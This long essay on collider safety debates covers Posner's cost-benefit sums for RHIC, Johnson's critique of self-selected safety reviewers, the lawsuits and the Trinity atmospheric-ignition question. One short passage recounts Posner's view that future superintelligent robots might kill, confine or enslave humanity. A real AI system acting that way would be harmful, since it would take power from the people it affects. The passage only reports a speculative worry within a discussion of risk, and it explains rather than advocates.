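A second argument can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. Having other people repeat the calculations also helps, though it will not expose a mistaken theory that everyone shares. The theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets are not independent, as Kent had noted.

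Giddings and Mangano's arguments about black holes also depend on one another, but in a way that strengthens the case, because if the first fails, the second is more likely to hold. If the quantum principles behind evaporation are wrong, black holes probably cannot shed their charge either, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is already evidence against any danger from charged black holes.

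## How did Posner weigh the collider risk?

Richard Posner asked whether the physics was worth the danger, whereas Kent, and later Ord and colleagues, asked whether physicists were entitled to call the danger negligible. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner assigned a dollar value to the human race, multiplied it by a small probability of extinction, and weighed the result against the benefits of RHIC. The calculation came out slightly against running the collider.

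### Why he took the danger seriously

Posner was a federal appeals judge and a founder of law and economics, a school that judges legal rules by their costs and benefits and has often opposed regulation. He sorted catastrophes into four kinds and examined one example of each at length: asteroid impacts (natural), a strangelet made in a collider (a scientific accident), climate change (a side effect of ordinary activity) and bioterrorism (deliberate).

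He thought people neglected all four for similar reasons. Events with no historical record are easy to dismiss, especially after many false prophecies of doom. In a talk described in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he called this the "imagination cost" and said such hazards were "too weird for most people to take seriously". His remedy was cost-benefit analysis, because a small probability multiplied by a vast loss can be a large number even if nobody can picture the event.

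The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already defended cost-benefit analysis as a way to correct predictable errors of judgement. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, saw Posner moving towards that view after years of scepticism about psychological approaches to economics. In his review of the book (2005), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, welcomed Posner's use of cost-benefit analysis to argue for government intervention, because the method was more often used to argue against it.

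Posner was also unconvinced that physicists had settled the question. He knew of the loophole in the lunar argument about strangelets. But he dismissed vacuum decay, arguing that if a machine as powerful as RHIC could cause it, some older civilisation would already have built one and destroyed the universe. This argument is much weaker than the one based on counting cosmic rays, because it assumes that aliens exist and have built accelerators.

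### The sum for RHIC

Stone set out Posner's figures with page references to the book. RHIC cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run, and Posner assumed a working life of ten years. He discounted later years at 3%, so ten equal annual payments are worth about as much as 8.5 of those payments made today.

| Item | Value today |
|---|---|
| Construction | −$0.6 billion |
| Running costs, $130 million a year | −$1.1 billion |
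| Benefits, $250 million a year | +$2.1 billion |
| Result if there is no risk | +$0.4 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction, $60 million a year | −$0.5 billion |
| Result with the risk included | −$0.1 billion |

Posner got the $60 million by multiplying a one in ten million chance of extinction by a loss of $600 trillion. He also quoted Dar and colleagues' bound of one in five million a year, but used the lower figure for the sake of argument.

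Posner called his figure for the benefits a "wild guess", according to Wiener. Past accelerators had contributed to medical scanners and computer chip manufacturing, but nobody knew what RHIC would contribute. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that Posner suspected the true value was near zero or even negative. If the benefits were worth $200 million a year, RHIC would barely cover its costs even with no risk, while $261 million a year would be enough to cover Posner's estimate of the risk as well.

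Changing each input tenfold, with the others held at Posner's values, gives these results:

| Input | Posner's value | Result if ten times higher | Result if ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of extinction | 1 in 10 million | −$4.7 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Loss from extinction | $600 trillion | −$4.7 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Annual benefits | $250 million | +$19 billion | −$2.0 billion |
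| Annual running costs | $130 million | −$10 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| Construction cost | $600 million | −$5.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Discount rate | 3% | −$0.4 billion | −$0.01 billion |

The accounts give fairly reliable figures for the two costs, and changing the discount rate never reverses the conclusion. The other three inputs are guesses, and any of them could easily be off by a factor of ten. With the other inputs unchanged, RHIC passes the cost-benefit test only if the annual probability of disaster is below about one in 12 million.

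By Stone's account, Posner concluded that RHIC ought to close, at least temporarily. But it had already been running for four years, and closing it would not recover the $600 million. On his figures, each further year would bring $250 million in benefits against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected loss, a net gain of $60 million. His calculation therefore supports keeping RHIC open, even though it is an argument against having built it.

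### A price for everyone

Economists infer the value of a life from how much money people demand to accept small risks. A worker who wants $7,000 to accept a one in 1,000 chance of death values their life at $7,000 ÷ 0.001, or $7 million, which was close to the usual American figure. Posner cut this to $50,000 for risks as remote as a collider disaster. He then doubled the world population of six billion to account for future generations. At $50,000 each, 12 billion lives came to $600 trillion.

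Posner argued that the usual estimates of the value of a life came from rich countries and from larger risks, and that people pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely deaths. But they would pay very little even if the value of a life stayed the same. At $7 million a life, avoiding a one in ten million chance of death is worth 70 cents, compared with half a cent at Posner's figure. Parson objected that, in standard theory, the price per unit of risk is constant for risks below about one in 1,000. The philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's argument "bizarre".

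It also makes a smaller catastrophe elsewhere in the book count as worse than human extinction. For an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, Posner valued each life at $2 million because that risk is less remote. The loss came to $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone.

According to Wiener, Posner recognised that economic theory did not support the lower value. He used it to show that precautions were justified even if each life was given a low value. At $7 million each, the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion, and RHIC would fail the test at any annual probability above about one in 850 million. Counting future generations could make the loss much larger, but Posner did not know how much weight to give them. With a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Counting every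 future life equally, however, would leave the present generation with almost nothing.

### Per year or per decade?

Reviewers disagree about what period the one-in-ten-million risk covers. Stone and Parson give it as an annual probability, while Hemel's article in Harvard's student newspaper, *The End of the World As We Know It*, gives it as the chance over RHIC's whole ten years.

Posner's arithmetic shows that his one-in-ten-million probability of disaster is annual. He multiplied it by $600 trillion to get an expected loss of $60 million, and then added up ten years of such losses to get $500 million. If the probability had covered the whole decade, the total could not have exceeded $60 million, and RHIC would have passed his cost-benefit test by more than $350 million. The annual probability comes to about one in a million over the decade. It implies 600 expected deaths a year, ten times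 the number that Hemel calculated.

The confusion may have started with the figures Posner used. Parson explains that Posner interpolated between upper bounds from two teams. Hemel gives these bounds as one in 500,000 and one in 500 million, both over ten years. But one in 500 million is Dar and colleagues' main bound for a single year. One in 500,000 matches a bound that the 1999 panel published for RHIC's whole planned life, based on heavy nuclei striking iron on the Moon.

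If those are the sources, Posner took a midpoint between a ten-year risk and a one-year risk. As annual risks, the two bounds are one in 5 million and one in 500 million, and their geometric mean is one in 50 million. At that probability, RHIC passes the cost-benefit test by about $300 million. However, Parson also reads the one in 500,000 as annual, so the mistake may not be Posner's.

### Can a bound stand in for an estimate?

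Hemel asked several Harvard physicists about Posner's probability, and all rejected it. John Huth, who chaired the department, said the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". Gary Feldman added that weighing risks against benefits helps only if the risk is not zero.

Some of the physicists' reasons were weaker than their confidence suggested. Gerald Gabrielse cited the survival of the Moon but did not mention the loophole in that argument that Posner had described in his book. Masahiro Morii pointed to the Tevatron's more concentrated energy, but that machine collided single protons and antiprotons, which supply too few quarks for a strangelet. Even so, the physicists had found a real fault in Posner's number, which came from upper limits on the risk rather than from any theory of how likely strangelets were.

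An upper bound on the risk can be used in a cost-benefit analysis, but it gives only the largest possible expected loss. If that loss is smaller than the project's net benefit, the project passes whatever the true risk is. If it is larger, the analysis is inconclusive, because the true risk could still be zero. Dar and colleagues' main bound is one in 500 million a year, which makes the expected loss at most $10 million over RHIC's life at Posner's price for extinction. RHIC's net benefit without the risk was about $400 million, so it passes easily if the bound holds. If each life is valued at $7 million, the same bound gives a maximum expected loss of about $700 million, and the analysis no longer justifies running RHIC but doesn't show that it should close.

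Posner treated this second kind of result as conclusive. Parson suggested replacing loosely defined upper bounds with best guesses, because the bounds can give almost any answer. The bounds Kent compared ranged from one in a million a year to two in a trillion. With extinction valued at a loss of $600 trillion, the maximum expected loss ranges from $5 billion to $10,000.

A figure interpolated between two upper bounds is not an estimate of the risk either. If both bounds are sound, the risk is no higher than the lower one, and a midpoint is above it. Posner's figure of one in ten million is 50 times higher than Dar and colleagues' main bound. He could have defended it by doubting their argument. For example, a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by a one in 10,000 annual chance of disaster if it is, also gives one in ten million. But he would have had to defend those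 two figures, which are no easier to establish.

Posner may also overstate the risk by counting a separate chance of disaster in each of ten years, because, as Kapusta points out, dangerous strangelets may not exist at all. Suppose there was a one in ten million chance that they do, and that RHIC would then have made one in its first year. The danger would come only once, so the expected loss would be $60 million in total and RHIC would pass Posner's test.

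Posner considered whether RHIC's safe running had reduced the risk. He contrasted it with stepping on an object that might be a land mine, where you learn a good deal if it doesn't explode. He thought four quiet years at RHIC did not refute a probability that was tiny to begin with. Stone answered that, by the ordinary rules of probability, those years must have lowered it somewhat. How much depends on how easily RHIC would make strangelets if nature allows them. If it would do so readily, the four years are as informative as stepping on the object safely, but if it would make one only by an extremely rare accident, we learn very little from them.

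### Working backwards from spending

For several of the catastrophes he considered, Posner had no probability that he trusted. He instead divided what governments spent each year on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause, which gives the annual probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, society is probably spending too little.

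| Disaster | Annual spending | Loss | Implied annual probability | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid killing 1.5 billion people | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 770 million | 1 in 250,000 (a British task force) |
| Germ attack killing 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 (Parson's guess) |
| Abrupt climate change | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | Roughly 1 in 10,000 (Parson) |

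Parson found an arithmetical error in the book's last implied probability, one in 388,000. The error made the neglect of climate change look ten times worse than it was.

The method works best for asteroids, because astronomers can count them. Even if their estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, it would still be far above the implied probability. The method is of little use for the collider. Posner said that nobody was spending money to reduce the risk, which makes the implied probability zero. Counting the cost of the safety reviews, at a generous $1 million a year, raises it to one in 600 million, but there is no independent estimate to compare it with. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff called this the weakest link in Posner's main argument, since it is hard to know that we are doing too little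 about these risks if nobody knows how large they are.

The implied probability also depends on what counts as spending. Posner counted only biodefence research as spending against a germ attack. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of*, a report on the 2005 talk, would add intelligence work, military action and much of medical biotechnology. It guesses that the implied probability would then be between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which is no longer obviously too low.

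Parson's objection was more basic. The right amount to spend depends on how much safety the next dollar buys, and Posner's method compares only totals. Suppose that spending E reduces the probability P of a loss L according to

P = k × E⁻ᵃ

where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works. The total of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, is then smallest when

E ÷ L = a × P

Posner's ratio, E ÷ L, equals the probability only if a is 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however bad the disaster would be. Parson would accept the method as a rough guide where the numbers are very far apart, as they are for asteroids.

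A planned upgrade of RHIC would have raised its collision rate fortyfold. Posner thought the costs, benefits and probabilities were too uncertain for a full cost-benefit analysis, so he used what he called the tolerable-windows approach, which looks for a range of responses that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. He concluded that the laboratory should postpone the upgrade while physicists did more research on its safety. Delay does relatively little harm if the physics can still be discovered later, so recommending it requires much less precise estimates than deciding to close the machine.

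### One framework for four risks?

Posner claimed that a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis could help with all four catastrophes. Parson agreed that each deserved more attention but thought the claim failed, partly because Posner kept abandoning the framework himself. On climate change, Posner argued for an emissions tax without estimating its cost, and on bioterrorism he relied on his own judgement of how much liberty people should give up for security.

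Parson thought that cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids and, for the most part, climate change, where the aim is to buy safety at a reasonable price. In the collider case, the only evident way to reduce the risk is to stop or restrict the research. People must decide how much danger to accept for the sake of knowledge, and Parson doubted that adding up what each person would pay could represent that choice. He expected officials to decide on other grounds and construct the numbers afterwards. The RHIC calculation supports his view to some extent, since changing a wild guess about benefits by 5% would reverse its result. But Parson also credited the exercise with making people ask what a collider is for, and with treating publicly funded science as something the public may control.

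### The machines he set aside

Posner's book discusses superintelligent machines, but not as one of its four main risks. He compared them to genetically modified salmon that escape and outcompete the native fish. He reasoned that since chess is modelled on war and computers had already beaten the world champion, robots "several generations from now" might be able to defeat any nation. He wrote that they might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

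He nevertheless set the danger aside. He thought software, not hardware, was the obstacle to matching the human brain, and Parson reports that he dismissed such machines because they would need decades of scientific advance. He treated self-replicating nanotechnology similarly, arguing that there was plenty of time to learn about it before having to respond.

Stone thought that Posner had overestimated the difficulty of the software, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to reason by 2030 or 2040. The blogger Peter (2005), in a generally favourable review titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that Posner's book gave AI so little attention. Posner's reason for setting AI aside was about timing, so it did not limit how great the danger could be, and it would weaken as the technology improved.

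### Who should review dangerous research?

Posner did not want scientists to judge the risks of their own work. Brookhaven had chosen the 1999 panel, and he argued that the panel's members stood to gain prestige and career advantages if RHIC succeeded. He proposed that Congress require projects in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics to go before a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board, which would have power to forbid any project that posed an "undue risk to human survival".

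He also proposed a science court, in which a judge with some scientific training would sit at a round table with neutrally chosen experts and decide without a jury. Law schools might supply such judges by requiring students to show proficiency in a science.

Kapusta called Posner's perspective legitimate but defended the panel. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration, and its two theorists had never written a paper together before the review. He added that physicists enjoy attacking one another's calculations. These points address whether the panelists were too close to one another, but Posner's complaint was that all four belonged to a field whose members wanted RHIC to run. Kapusta understood why a lawyer would want opposing teams, and he thought training more lawyers in science was a splendid idea, though he noted that lawyers with scientific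 backgrounds usually go into patent law.

Others distrusted the experts. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a review that accused Posner of being "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that only political negotiation could settle differences over risk. Fischhoff noted that a cynic would expect scientists to favour courts where they judged their own disputes by their own methods. The libertarian Mises Institute objected that more government was an odd remedy because the government already owned RHIC.

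Wiener worried that preventing one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that still hit the Earth. A board that could only forbid research would see the dangers of each project but might overlook those the research could help avert.

The board would also have to decide what makes a risk "undue". If it used Posner's calculation, a member who valued RHIC's discoveries at $250 million a year would have voted against building it, and one who valued them at $270 million would have voted in favour, even if they agreed about the risk from strangelets.

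## Who decided that the colliders were safe, and could a court have done so?

Brookhaven and CERN each chose the people who reviewed the safety of their own collider, and most of those people had an interest in its success. Nobody set up a board like the one Posner proposed. The law professor Eric Johnson wrote two long articles about the labs' review arrangements and the attempts to challenge them in court.

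### The reviewers and their interests

According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), each member of the 1999 panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for theoretical work. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote the supernova paper while working at CERN, which was planning similar collisions of heavy nuclei. CERN called its 2003 group independent, although one of the six members was a CERN physicist. All five members of the 2008 group came from CERN's theory division, and CERN did not describe them as independent.

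The 2008 group relied mainly on a paper by Giddings and Mangano. Mangano worked at CERN and belonged to the group. Giddings worked at the University of California and had no CERN post while writing the paper, but CERN had already accepted his application for a visiting position, which he held in 2009. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson thought it would be "a scandal of epic proportions" if a drug company sold a medicine because five of its employees had declared it safe, relying on research by one employee and one future visitor.

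Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the CERN group before physicists elsewhere could read it. Both the paper and the group's report went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee in May 2008, and CERN released them only after the committee approved them. *Physical Review D* later published the paper after peer review, and the UK Institute of Physics and a committee of the American Physical Society endorsed the report.

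Particle physicists also had reason to fear for their whole field. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a much larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and many jobs disappeared. Some of the project's supporters partly blamed physicists for not sticking together. Mangano told a conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

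The public had been promised an investigation, but at least one Brookhaven reviewer made up his mind before the panel had finished its work. In August 1999, Robert Jaffe told a student newspaper that the safety question was "absurd". He said the laboratory's director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation. Jaffe may well have had good physical reasons for his view.

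### Could anyone else have done the work?

The physicists' main defence was that nobody outside their field could follow the arguments. In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, told colleagues that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists in other fields. The group had therefore written a simpler account of it. The physicist Brian Cox argued that when a subject's language is this opaque, people should at some point accept experts' views.

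The laboratories also published the work, so anyone could look for mistakes, and Kent, Calogero and Plaga all found errors or gaps without an invitation from either laboratory. Johnson found an error in Kent's paper. He had quoted its figure of one in 5,000 for the risk that the 1999 panel had called comfortable, but could not reproduce it when he tried a few years later. He asked Kent, who corrected the figure to one in 10,000 in 2015.

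A lawyer could check what a risk bound meant, which was where the physicists had made some of their worst mistakes, but could not easily check how a black hole slows down inside a white dwarf. Johnson suspected that few people had both the training and the incentive to check the physics. They also had little time, since CERN released the 2008 papers less than three months before the LHC's first beams.

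Defenders of the LHC also pointed out that physicists live on the Earth too, and love their children. In a later article, Johnson answered this with moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when other people bear part of the harm. For example, the astronaut Mike Mullane once stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch its return through the atmosphere. His seat was below, next to the escape hatch he was supposed to open in an emergency. He shared the extra danger, but he got the view while his four crewmates bore most of the risk.

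The same reasoning applies to a physicist with a collider. Anyone might sensibly ignore a one in fifty million chance of their own death for the sake of work they love, but when everyone on Earth runs the same risk, the expected number of deaths is Kent's figure of 120.

### Six lawsuits

Johnson's articles describe six attempts to stop the colliders through the courts. No judge had ruled on the physics in any of them by November 2009.

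| Court | Date | What the plaintiffs wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court, San Francisco | Filed May 1999 | An order stopping RHIC because of the "risk of death" | No ruling on the danger; the government claimed immunity |
| US federal court, New York | Filed March 2000 | A ruling that RHIC broke environmental law | Dismissed in May 2000 because of the similar San Francisco suit |
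| Zurich district court | June 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights | August 2008 | A temporary halt to the LHC | Refused in a brief e-mail without reasons |
| US federal court, Hawaii | 2008 | An environmental study before the LHC ran | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction |
| German courts | 2008–2009 | An order making Germany use its CERN membership to prevent full-power running | Unsuccessful; an appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court was pending in early 2009 |

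Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* letter-writer, brought both RHIC suits. He and Luis Sancho brought the Hawaii case without a lawyer. The United States had helped pay for the LHC, so they relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor found that the American contribution was not enough to bring the LHC under that law. She treated the plaintiffs' fears with respect, writing that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that those fears were a matter for politics.

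Even a victory in Hawaii would only have forced the government to write a study. In 1997 another group had tried to stop NASA from launching Cassini, a spacecraft that carried plutonium and would fly close to the Earth on its way to Saturn. The judge in that case did examine NASA's environmental study. He found that it covered everything the law required, and held that the court could not second-guess the agency's expertise.

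Johnson thought American courts had the power to stop a dangerous experiment. His best precedent was a 1946 case about a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. A lower court had refused to intervene because a fatal accident was so unlikely. The appeals court reversed the decision, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". CERN had no immunity in the United States, and Johnson believed its computing work in Illinois gave the courts there authority over it.

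### Where the ordinary rules break down

If a judge had agreed to hear the case, the plaintiffs would first have asked for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until a full trial. Under one American test, they must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would hurt them far more than granting it would hurt the other side. Losing the Earth would outweigh any delay to an experiment, so alleging that risk is enough to meet the second condition. The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious. The hearing might take place only ten days after CERN learned of the suit.

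The judge would turn to expert witnesses, who in Johnson's words are "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". American judges can exclude unreliable experts by asking three main questions:

- **Can anyone test the theory?** Only a disaster would prove the critics right, and no period of safe running would prove CERN right.
- **Have other scientists reviewed it?** Journals had rejected the critics' papers, but physicists had read and answered some of them online.
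- **Do scientists generally accept it?** They accepted CERN's view, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that these same scientists had misjudged their own experiment.

Johnson overstated the first point. People can test many steps in the safety arguments, even though nobody can safely test the whole disaster. For example, astronomers can measure the ages and magnetic fields of white dwarfs, and the 1999 panel took its figures for strangelet production from an older accelerator.

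Johnson also found cost-benefit analysis useless for this question, because extinction can be given almost any price. Posner had put it at $600 trillion. Counting $129,000 a year for each of six billion people until the Sun destroys the Earth gives about $4 septillion (4 followed by 24 zeros). But American courts generally award nothing for death itself, only for the victim's suffering beforehand and the family's losses afterwards. A quick end to the world would involve no suffering beforehand and leave no family to compensate, so the loss would be zero.

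If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is exactly zero and infinite when it is any higher. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance", which could be read as a probability of zero or of one in a trillion.

### Judging the people instead of the physics

Johnson proposed that judges look at how scientists had reached their conclusion. Courts are used to this kind of question, and they can order an organisation to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. He suggested four subjects:

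- **How settled the theory is.** A court should have less confidence in new ideas and in fields where opinion is changing quickly.
- **How likely mistakes are.** Long arguments with many assumptions offer more chances for error. Giddings and Mangano took their data on five of their eight white dwarfs from a single 2007 paper, whose astronomers probably never imagined that anyone would use it to judge the safety of a collider.
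- **Whether the group discourages doubt.** Close-knit groups with a preferred answer tend to dismiss outsiders and silence their own doubters.
- **Whether the reviewers stand to gain.** A court would look at jobs, funding and careers.

On the first subject, Johnson pointed out that the physicists had changed their main argument about black holes twice in ten years, and he said they had abandoned the argument from evaporation. But Giddings and Mangano had kept that argument and added others in case it failed, which made the case for safety stronger.

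According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*, an article about Johnson's work, the calculations used to reassure the public about RHIC were seriously flawed. But the most striking errors Kent found were in what the physicists said their bounds meant, and these did not undermine the theoretical case for safety.

For the third subject, Johnson drew on Ellis's talk at CERN. Ellis called the LHC's opponents "nuts". He asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. The joke is weak evidence of pressure, but Ellis's closing argument is more worrying. He said that the way to end the dispute was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks people would know the safety group was right. In Giddings and Mangano's calculations, a dangerous black hole would take at least tens of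 thousands of years to consume the Earth, so a few weeks without incident could not have confirmed that the group was right.

This kind of evidence helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but it is of little use in estimating the size of the danger. Physicists with careers at stake would probably defend a safe machine as strongly as a dangerous one. Almost every large project also has loyal insiders, so a court that treated loyalty as proof of danger could stop nearly anything. Johnson warned that frivolous objectors could manipulate courts that halted whatever they could not understand. He took no position on whether to stop the LHC, and considered a disaster very unlikely. His evidence seems to offer better grounds for ordering an independent review than for shutting down a machine.

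### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Johnson's 2016 article examined experiments run by the US government. American regulators often act when a company's product has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. But the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, mostly regulates itself. In the 1990s, proposals to put its laboratories under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed.

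Courts offer little help, because people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. Two of the main laws that give this consent date from 1946, before the expansion of government science. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mainly with the rules and decisions that agencies impose on others, and it is unclear whether judges can use it to review an experiment. The Federal Tort Claims Act provides only for compensation after an injury, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. It also exempts agencies' policy judgements, including how much risk to accept.

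NASA's risk estimate for Cassini shows how badly an agency can judge its own reliability. NASA put the chance that a software error would send the spacecraft into the Earth's atmosphere at three in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999, but within weeks NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a software error involving units of measurement. That loss makes three in a trillion very hard to believe, though it does not establish the true risk for Cassini.

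Johnson wanted courts to review such decisions without deferring to the agency. He argued that judges who don't specialize in science might do this better than the agencies, because the judges have no stake in the research.

### The 2014 request to look at RHIC again

By 2014 RHIC differed somewhat from the machine that the 1999 panel had reviewed. That February, Johnson and Michael Baram, an emeritus law professor at Boston University, called for a new assessment. Congress had just created a nine-member commission to examine the cost-effectiveness of the national laboratories, and they wanted the commission to consider the danger from strangelets as well.

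Zyga (2014), in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?*, sets out their reasons. RHIC was about to run at 18 times its design luminosity, or rate of collisions. It would also spend three weeks at 7.3 GeV per proton or neutron, instead of the original 100 GeV. The 1999 panel had thought that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies, so RHIC's high energy had reassured it. Johnson and Baram added that the panel had not been independent.

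The change in energy weakens the theoretical case but strengthens the evidence from the Moon, because less energetic cosmic rays are much more common. To match a 7.3 GeV collision, a cosmic ray striking the Moon needs only about 110 GeV per proton or neutron, compared with 20,000 GeV for a collision at RHIC's full energy. But the loophole about strangelets that form only at rest remains.

The higher collision rate weakens every bound in proportion. If RHIC had run at 18 times the planned rate for ten years at full energy, the main supernova bound would have risen from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. That was a good reason to recalculate the bounds, though it does not mean that RHIC had become dangerous.

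Brookhaven had already answered questions from Johnson and Baram about the changes. In an e-mail of 16 January 2014, its media office said laboratory physicists believed that past collisions had caused "no issue" and that RHIC was therefore "safe from any of these putative risks". Johnson replied in his 2016 article that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. Dar and colleagues had accepted that such growth could take years, centuries or longer.

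The laboratory could have given a better answer using RHIC's own measurements, which supported the view that its full-energy collisions were far too hot to make strangelets. Ellis and colleagues had used those measurements in 2008 to assess the LHC's safety, and physicists could have checked whether collisions at 7.3 GeV were also too hot. When Johnson's article appeared in 2016, nobody had carried out a new safety assessment, and Brookhaven's website still referred readers to the 1999 report.

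## Does the collider record justify dismissing other speculative catastrophes?

Both colliders ran for years without destroying the Earth. People have drawn three lessons from such cases. The first is that fears of this kind usually prove false, so the next one probably will too. The second, which is more demanding, is that people may dismiss a speculative catastrophe once somebody has found a low enough bound on its risk. The third is that scientists should review a dangerous-looking experiment before it starts, whatever they expect to find. Physicists faced a similar fear about the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and that case helps to test all three lessons.

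### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that the journalist Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

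Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. The two wrote a report, LA-602, with a third physicist. It is dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test explosion. But Bethe told Horgan that the answer had been "absolutely clear" before the test.

LA-602 compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, but electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is too transparent to hold that radiation in. The report's safety factor is

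energy lost ÷ energy gained

and the burning can spread only if this falls below 1. Wherever their knowledge was uncertain, the physicists chose to exaggerate the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they met, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most dangerous likely reaction. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, however, and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

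A margin of 1.6 is thin, since doubling the fusion rate would eliminate it. But later measurements suggest that the assumed rate was already at least double the true rate, and no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, the distance that a helium nucleus from the reaction travels in air, or too much energy would escape from its edges. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists expected at most 1% of the energy to be available for heating the air, so the requirement rises to over 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb. In a region that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the light around them, which would increase the safety factor.

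LA-602 concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. But it allowed a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Bethe (1946) made the case in public that March, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. The common elements of air and water are also common in stars, where they react over millions of years instead of exploding. Like the cosmic-ray argument, this one relies on harsher conditions that already occur in nature. Bethe acknowledged that physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only through theory, so he offered the stars as supporting evidence and relied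 mainly on nuclear physics. That physics was well tested because the energies were lower than those physicists normally used in the laboratory. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins".

### Compton's three in a million

Compton's reported limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes. By her account, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.) With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, nearly 60 times the figure that Kent thought no government would accept for RHIC.

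AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set this limit, because he never disputed Buck's article in the three years before he died, but his silence is weak evidence. When another physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

LA-602 supports Bethe in that it contains no probability. Its safety factor, like the 1999 panel's ratio for black holes, measures how far nature is from the dangerous condition. But a physicist can be wrong about what is physically impossible, and Bethe's reply does not address how confident anyone could justifiably be before the test. He had sounded more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine.

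Teller's confidence also had limits. Sam Cohen, who later developed the neutron bomb, recalled a talk at which Teller said a hydrogen bomb would be safe "by about a factor of ten". When someone asked how accurate the nuclear data were, Teller said they might be off by a factor of ten. Cohen added that later measurements and calculations showed a far larger safety margin.

### Do such fears usually prove false?

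In *Apocalypse Not Now*, published in Project Syndicate in 2013, the physicist Tony Rothman argued strongly that the collider record does justify dismissing other speculative catastrophes. He listed the scares about RHIC and the LHC, the Y2K bug, and the supposed end of the world in the Maya calendar in 2012. He complained that prophets whose predictions fail stay silent until the next one, while physicists waste time on refutations, lawsuits cost millions of dollars, and the public is distracted from real problems such as securing nuclear power plants. He wanted prophets of doom to answer for their predictions, or at least forfeit a bottle of champagne. *Doomsday Fears at RHIC* (Gutierrez, 2000) had taken a similar line, blaming "alarmist journalism" for the public's fears.

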